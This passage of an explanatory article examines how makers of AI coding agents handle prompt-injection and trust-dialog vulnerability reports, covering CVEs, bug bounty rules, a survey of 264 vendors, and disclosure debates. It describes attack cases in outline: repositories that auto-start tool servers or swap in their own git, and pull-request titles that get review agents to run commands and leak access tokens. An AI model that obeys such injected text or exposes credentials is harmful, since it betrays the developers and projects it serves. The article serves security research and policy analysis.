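| CVE-2026-21852 | Redirect Claude Code's traffic to an attacker's address | The user's requests go to the service they chose | 2.0.65 |
| CVE-2026-33068 | Skip the trust dialog | The user gets to decide | 2.1.53 |

Armor1's *What "Code That Runs Before You Click Trust" Means* describes further ways to run code in Claude Code before the trust dialog. Anthropic quietly patched them in December 2025, and the public account followed on 30 April 2026.

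When the dialog appeared too late or not at all, Anthropic could not say that the user had accepted the risk, because the user had not yet been asked to. By GitHub's standard, the user had already trusted the code by downloading the repository and starting Claude Code in it. But by providing a dialog, Anthropic had told users that they would still get to decide whether to trust it.

### What does accepting a folder approve?

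Adversa AI's own report, which Anthropic declined, concerns what happens after the user accepts a folder. A repository can include one file that defines a tool server and another that approves the server in advance. When the user accepts the folder, Claude Code immediately starts the server with the user's full permissions and no sandbox, even if the model never calls a tool.

Adversa AI reports that Anthropic considers this the boundary "functioning as designed". Under this rule, a user who accepts the folder consents to the whole project configuration, including any programs it starts. This rule is clearer than Cursor's because it identifies when the user agreed. It resembles Anthropic's answer on the STDIO transport, where the company left it to developers to control what they pass to the launcher.

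Adversa AI accepts where Anthropic drew the line but argues that users don't know what they are agreeing to. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog warned that the project's tool servers could run code and offered to open the folder with them disabled. The newer dialog asks whether the user created or trusts the project, and explains that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". A tool server can read files anywhere the user can, including saved credentials and other projects, so the user is permitting much more than "here" suggests.

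Other agents ask for the same consent but give different amounts of detail. Adversa AI found that Gemini CLI warns about project tool servers and lists them by name, Cursor's command-line agent warns about them without a list, and Copilot CLI doesn't mention them. All four preselect the answer that grants trust and start the servers once the user accepts. The maker of an agent with a vague prompt can therefore cite broader consent from a user who was given less information.

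Adversa AI's best argument comes from how Anthropic treats other settings. If a project tries to turn off permission checks for Claude's built-in tools, the user gets a second, red warning with refusal preselected, so Anthropic evidently does not think that accepting a folder is enough consent for everything in it. Yet a project that starts its own programs produces no second warning.

OpenAI has drawn a similar distinction in Codex. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) explains that even after users trust a project, Codex asks them to review its hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in a session. Codex records each hook's definition and asks again if it changes. But it starts a tool server defined in the same project without a second review, even though this also runs a program on the user's computer.

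Datadog Security Labs also found that a Claude Code project could change the list of directories the computer searches for programs. Claude Code then ran the repository's version of git during startup. The result is much like Mindgard's, except that this user has accepted the folder first. Under Anthropic's rule the user consented, although few people would expect a question about trusting a project to cover which copy of git runs.

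Developers can't easily judge whether a project is safe to trust. An attacker needs only one hiding place, while a reviewer has to find them all, as Datadog Security Labs observes. These places include settings, editor tasks and ordinary programs. In a campaign that Microsoft described, attackers posing as recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects as part of a job interview. Datadog Security Labs advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without credentials.

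The consent discussed so far covers files that software runs automatically. When text only suggests a command to the model, the approval prompts that makers build into their tools are evidence that opening the project did not authorize the command. According to Cursor's documentation, terminal commands need the user's approval by default. If opening a folder already approved every command its text might suggest, asking again would serve no purpose. A user who opens a project under those rules has agreed to let the agent read a stranger's instructions, but has kept the right to refuse the commands it proposes in response.

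That right can disappear if the user chooses a mode that runs commands without asking. Cursor describes its run modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary", so a maker can reasonably reject a report that only shows a model running a bad command in such a mode. The maker would have much weaker grounds for rejecting the report if the user had left approval on and the command ran anyway.

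When an agent runs automatically, no user is there to be asked whether to trust its input. Many teams run Claude Code on a build server to examine proposed changes to their software, and Adversa AI found that the trust dialog does not appear there. A stranger who submits a change containing a tool server can get it started on that machine, with access to any secrets the build holds. Anthropic can still point out that the team chose to run the agent on outsiders' changes. But the team made that choice before the stranger wrote anything, and made it so that the agent would examine code no one had yet agreed to trust.

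### When a prompt becomes a promise

A confirmation prompt can supply the explicit security policy that a CNA would otherwise have to infer. If a program has one, a researcher can show that the program acted before the user answered or did something the prompt did not cover. The model may be just as easy to manipulate without a prompt, but a report of either failure is easier to judge and gives the maker something specific to fix.

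This also gives makers a reason to promise little. A maker whose agent never asks the user for approval cannot break a promise to ask, and if the agent asks a vague question, it is hard to show that it did more than the user approved. The CVE rule on insecure defaults limits that advantage, since never asking can itself count as an insecure default.

The security documentation for CoCo Desktop, an agent application from the data company Snowflake, is more specific and lists separate trust boundaries, each with its own approval. Until the user trusts a workspace, the agent cannot read its files, and the project's hooks, tool servers, skills and written instructions stay disabled. If one of those hooks ran before then, Snowflake could not easily defend this by saying that the user had opened the folder.

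## Do bug bounties pay for these reports?

A bounty programme sets out which findings a company will pay for, and its scope can be narrower or wider than the company's own idea of a vulnerability. Cursor's bounty generally excludes reports that depend on malicious input, yet Cursor fixed the `git.exe` flaw. OpenAI now pays for some findings that do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability.

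### A survey of 264 vendors

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI companies handle reports from outside researchers. They took the companies from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm. They then searched bounty platforms, the web and the companies' own sites for rules on reporting flaws. Two of their three main percentages are shares of all the companies, but the third is a share of policy statements:

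| Finding | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 36% have no channel for reporting flaws | 96 of the 264 companies |
| 18% address AI security explicitly | 48 of the 264 companies |
| 71% put prompt injection in scope | 10 of the 14 policy statements that mention it |

At most ten of the 264 companies accept prompt injection by name, and some of those may still want proof of harm.

To classify the policies, the researchers extracted all 422 passages about AI. Two of them independently coded the same 100 passages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One researcher then coded the rest.

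The paper sorts the companies into three classes. The 46 proactive companies explain how they treat AI reports, though eight of them offer only an unpaid side channel. The 115 silent ones take reports but have not updated their rules for AI. Of the 103 restrictive ones, 96 have no reporting channel and seven refuse AI reports. The 46 proactive companies and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53 that mention AI, which doesn't match the paper's count of 48.

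A company whose policy doesn't mention these reports may still act on them. Piao and colleagues class Cursor's policy as silent, but note that Cursor had patched a flaw in which prompt injection led its agent to run code. A researcher can't tell beforehand how a company with a silent policy will respond.

The wording of a report may affect its chances. When policies defined an AI flaw by the security violation it caused, such as unauthorised access to data, they accepted it in 29 of 32 mentions. They accepted jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, in only 3 of 11. This supports Thacker's advice to name the specific failure instead of the injection.

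Eight companies said they exclude AI reports for lack of demonstrable impact, and seven because the model was behaving as expected. Five cited results that nobody could reliably reproduce, four considered the risk low enough to accept, and two said they could not patch the problem. Maintainers usually reply that the behaviour is intended, and bounty programmes often give that reason too.

In a study covering the period up to August 2025, only 33 programmes both paid for AI flaws and published their rewards. Twenty used the same reward scale for AI flaws as for other flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less. Several large companies have changed their rules since August 2025.

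### What the programmes pay for

Anthropic published its current bounty rules on HackerOne on 7 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March, alongside its existing security programme. Google launched a separate programme for AI products in October 2025 (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub each have rules for their own Copilot products.

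0DIN, a Mozilla programme, pays for reports of flaws in other companies' products. In *0DIN Expands*, Eddings (2026) announced that the programme would cover 29 agent products as well as the models behind them.

| Programme | Does prompt injection alone qualify? | What a report must show | What the programme excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The rules do not name it | A flaw in code or infrastructure, with a working demonstration | Jailbreaks and other problems with model output |
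| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | No | An outsider's text makes a victim's agent do harm or leak sensitive data | Jailbreaks |
| Google | No | A harmful result, such as an unwanted action or stolen data | Injections as such, jailbreaks, alignment issues |
| GitHub Copilot | No | The agent crosses a limit set by its repository | Known injection techniques |
| Microsoft Copilot | Not if only the attacker is affected | An effect on someone else | Publicly known flaws; patterns under broad mitigation |
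| 0DIN | No | An agent reads or changes private data, or runs code affecting it | Prompts the victim has to paste in |

OpenAI requires that the attack work at least half the time. A model can react differently to the same text on different runs, so this rule keeps staff from investigating flukes. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If an attack works 10% of the time and a stranger can post 20 issues, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, assuming the attempts are independent. Anthropic asks for steps that reproduce the flaw but sets no minimum success rate, and neither do the four criteria that Eddings lists for agents.

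Google may pay for the effects of a prompt injection rather than for the injection itself, which would explain why two accounts of its rules differ. SecurityWeek reports that prompt injections are out of scope, but OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two among the bugs that qualify. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

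Google's earlier reward criteria, reproduced in Dark Reading's *Establishing reward criteria for reporting bugs in AI products*, covered injections that the victim could not see and that changed the victim's account. Google (2023) also ruled out rewards for issues it already knew about.

The phrase in the title of Piao and colleagues' study also comes from Google. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe abuse risks as "often inherent to product features" and state that Google should often keep such features but add protections. A maintainer of `run_command` could agree with all of this, but Google drew a different conclusion and invited reports about missing protections instead of closing them because the feature was intentional.

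GitHub says it knows about prompt injection, including invisible instructions in issues and repository files, and lists it as ineligible for a bounty. To qualify, a report about Copilot's agent has to show that the agent got beyond its own repository, or that its changes went through without the review they needed. In *Ineligible submissions*, GitHub explains that it excludes some reports because a feature is "working as intended" and others because it accepts a low risk in exchange for usability.

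Microsoft's exclusion resembles the access test. In the December 2024 version, Microsoft listed injections that affect only the attacker as typically earning no reward. It also excludes patterns for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations", and directs reports of flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. A researcher who attributes a Copilot injection to the model may therefore end up reporting it to OpenAI, whose safety programme covers agents but not jailbreaks.

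Anthropic lists two limits that directly affect coding agents. It is working on a general fix for bypasses of Claude Code's permission prompt, and warns that it will probably close reports the fix will cover as duplicates. It also says that when a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking, and other software then runs those files, the result is "the responsibility of the user". Anthropic's separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks, which work whatever the request.

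0DIN bases part of its severity rating on what the victim has to do. An attack that triggers by itself ranks highest, one that needs a routine action is in the middle, and one that needs persuasion is lowest. Eddings's example of persuasion is "review this PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), but his example of a top submission is an issue that steals secrets when the user has an agent review it. The difference seems to be whether the attacker had to talk the user into the review. According to 0DIN's *Program Scope*, rewards start at $500 and reach $15,000 for severe findings.

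Under these rules, the harmless demonstration used for the three kinds of tool would earn little. If an agent reads the stranger's issue and passes `echo hello` to `run_command`, the researcher has shown that outside text can reach a shell. But printing a word harms nobody and accesses no private data, so OpenAI and 0DIN could both reject the report. The report would be stronger if it showed that the same route exposes a credential.

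The requirement to show impact can conflict with Anthropic's instruction to exploit a flaw no further than necessary to prove that it exists. A cautious researcher may stop at `echo hello` and fail to show enough impact to earn a reward.

### Guan's three reports

The security researcher Aonan Guan ran into this with Anthropic. He tested Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security flaws. It runs in GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when something happens in a repository. A stranger could put instructions in a pull request's title, and the agent would run commands and post the results publicly.

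Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that Guan's first demonstration in October 2025 ran only a harmless command that prints the name of the current account. When Anthropic asked whether he could also steal access tokens or its API key, he showed that he could.

Guan then worked with researchers at Johns Hopkins University to test Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, and found similar flaws. Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, gives the outcomes:

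| Agent | Payment | Severity | What the maker did |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | $100 | 9.4 out of 10, raised from 9.3 | Blocked one command and added warnings to its documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | No score given | Accepted the report and credited the researchers |
| Copilot Agent | $500 | No score given; GitHub first called the risk insignificant | Said it was looking for ways to restrict access further |

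The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* calls Google's payment undisclosed, so the $1,337 figure depends on Guan's account. By mid-April 2026, none of the three companies had assigned a CVE identifier or published an advisory for these flaws.

Anthropic paid the smallest reward for the one flaw with a critical score. Under its current rules, it pays $100 for reports that lead it to document a security risk, and it treats flaws in its GitHub Actions as less important unless they affect core assets. These rules help explain the amount, though they date from six months after the payment and may not have applied at the time. Anthropic told Guan that it had not designed the action to withstand prompt injection, and it now documents that the action should be used only on trusted pull requests.

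That condition is odd for a security reviewer, because strangers' pull requests need review most. The documentation suggests having a maintainer look at each outside contribution before the agent starts. This would help, but the maintainer would then be doing part of the review meant for the agent.

GitHub initially closed the Copilot report, saying it knew of the issue and could not reproduce it. Guan replied with code from the product that contained a filter meant to keep secrets from commands the agent runs. His attack got around this filter. GitHub reopened the report and paid in March 2026, but still described the problem as a known architectural limitation and the money as thanks for a thoughtful submission.

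None of the companies answered Lyons's questions, so their reasons for not issuing a CVE are uncertain. Anthropic and GitHub may have seen no new vulnerability to record, since both described a limit of the design. No similar description from Google is available.

Paying for a report, fixing the problem and issuing a CVE are evidently three separate decisions. Anthropic rated a flaw as critical and paid for it, but its fix blocked only one command, and Guan points out that another common command can read the same data. GitHub paid for a report although it had not yet fixed the issue and did not call it a new flaw. In the `git.exe` case, Cursor supplied the fix and VulnCheck supplied the CVE.

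Flaws that involve prompt injection can still receive CVEs at these companies. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists CVE-2025-53773, in which injected text led GitHub Copilot to edit a configuration file and then run code. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic assigned CVE-2026-54316 to a later flaw in Claude Code, in which prompt injection could lead to code execution and stolen credentials.

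Google also published an advisory in 2026 for Gemini CLI, with the maximum severity of 10.0. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) explains that Elad Meged of Novee Security had used the configuration Google recommends for untrusted input. The agent failed to enforce a restriction the operator had set. In Guan's test, the agent was persuaded to reveal its own key, and no such restriction was mentioned. That difference may explain why only Meged's finding led to an advisory, though Google has not said so.

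### When a fix comes without a CVE

Guan told Lyons that he knows some users are pinned to a vulnerable version. A pinned workflow specifies an exact release of an action and keeps using it until someone edits the file. If the maker releases a fix without an advisory, the workflow's owner has no particular reason to edit it. The Next Web adds that vulnerability scanners will not flag the flaw and security teams have nothing to track.

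New documentation has the same weakness. It reaches people who are about to install the agent, but someone who installed it a year ago is unlikely to read the instructions again. That person may still be running the agent on strangers' pull requests, which the maker now advises against.

Only some users are at risk. Guan notes that by default GitHub Actions withholds secrets from pull requests that come from an outsider's fork. An attacker therefore needs a project that has chosen to make secrets available to those pull requests. These are the projects that would benefit from a warning, and their owners may not realise that their settings are unusual.

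A CVE record would be more useful in some of the three cases than in others. Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's machines, so customers have no old version to replace and would mainly use a record to learn about past exposure. For the Claude action, no version could be listed as fully safe, because Anthropic says the action is not hardened against this kind of attack. Scanners might then flag every installation indefinitely, including those that only review trusted changes.

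An advisory without a CVE could solve part of that problem by explaining which set-ups are dangerous. CircleCI's users had advisories before its flaws had identifiers. The users of Guan's three agents had neither advisories nor identifiers, and learned of the risk from the researcher and the press.

### One bug or several?

Thacker writes in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that closing different injection bugs as duplicates has cost him and his friends money and leads developers to fix the wrong thing first. He asks bounty platforms to train their managers to tell the bugs apart.

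When several people report the same vulnerability, Anthropic pays only the first. It also awards a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. Otherwise, a researcher could reword one successful injection 50 times and ask for 50 payments. Microsoft also excludes patterns under broad mitigation, which saves it from paying for each example of a problem its engineers are already trying to solve.

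It is fair to count two reports as one bug if a single change would fix both. For example, two differently worded emails that make an assistant load the same kind of image are one bug, because blocking the image stops both. An email that makes the assistant send a message is a separate bug, since blocking images would not stop it. The CVE rules count vulnerabilities in much the same way.

Researchers often cannot apply this test themselves. If Anthropic closes a report about Claude Code's permission prompt because a general fix will cover the problem, only Anthropic knows what that fix will contain. The researcher has to wait for the release and try the attack again.

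Meged has nearly the opposite complaint. Anthropic paid him for several rounds of findings against the workflow it uses in its own Claude Code repository. Each patch closed the hole he had reported, but he also learned from it where to look next. In the last round, he recovered secrets without contacting an outside server or leaving anything in the logs.

Meged told Help Net Security that Anthropic had treated him well and that its fixes were not careless. He objects to paying for one bypass at a time, which suggests that the problem is fixed when the underlying design has not changed. He prefers Google's advisory, which described its change as an update to the trust model.

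Both complaints can be right. Thacker's email bugs share an injection but have different causes, so a programme that merges them pays too little and may leave some unfixed. Meged says his bypasses all come from one architectural cause, though their details differ. Paying him for each bypass rewarded him properly but did not get that cause fixed.

### Should researchers publish every injection?

Security researcher Michael Bargury thinks private reporting is the wrong way to handle most successful prompt injections. In mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he argues that private disclosure makes sense when a company can fix the flaw before attackers learn of it, but that prompt injection can't be fixed this way. A company can block one prompt, but researchers will find another, often on the same day, so calling the first one fixed gives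 users a false sense of safety.

He argues that a successful injection shows that a company chose to trade safety for a more capable agent, and that customers need to see such demonstrations to decide how much risk to accept. He compares injections to malware. Defenders share new malicious programs publicly, usually as a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Nobody privately reports each one to Microsoft or Apple as a flaw in the operating system.

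A malware hash lets defenders recognise a malicious file but doesn't let anyone run it. A hash of an injected prompt would show customers nothing, so Bargury would have to publish a working prompt to achieve his purpose. That is closer to publishing the malware itself than publishing its hash, and attackers could use the prompt before customers had restricted their agents.

Bargury still wants researchers to privately report flaws in an agent's architecture, because companies can make risky choices by mistake. Much of what Guan and Meged found fits this exception. GitHub's filter failed to keep secrets from the agent's commands, and Gemini CLI ignored an operator's restriction. The makers could fix both flaws without solving prompt injection, so keeping them secret for a time could protect users. A report that shows only a new wording for an old attack gives the maker much less to fix.

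Bargury and GitHub agree that one more working injection is not a new vulnerability, so GitHub declines to pay for it and Bargury wants the public to see it. These positions are compatible unless a company calls a technique known and also asks researchers to keep examples of it secret. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until it gives written permission. A researcher whose report Anthropic closes as a duplicate could therefore go unpaid and still have to wait for permission to warn anyone.
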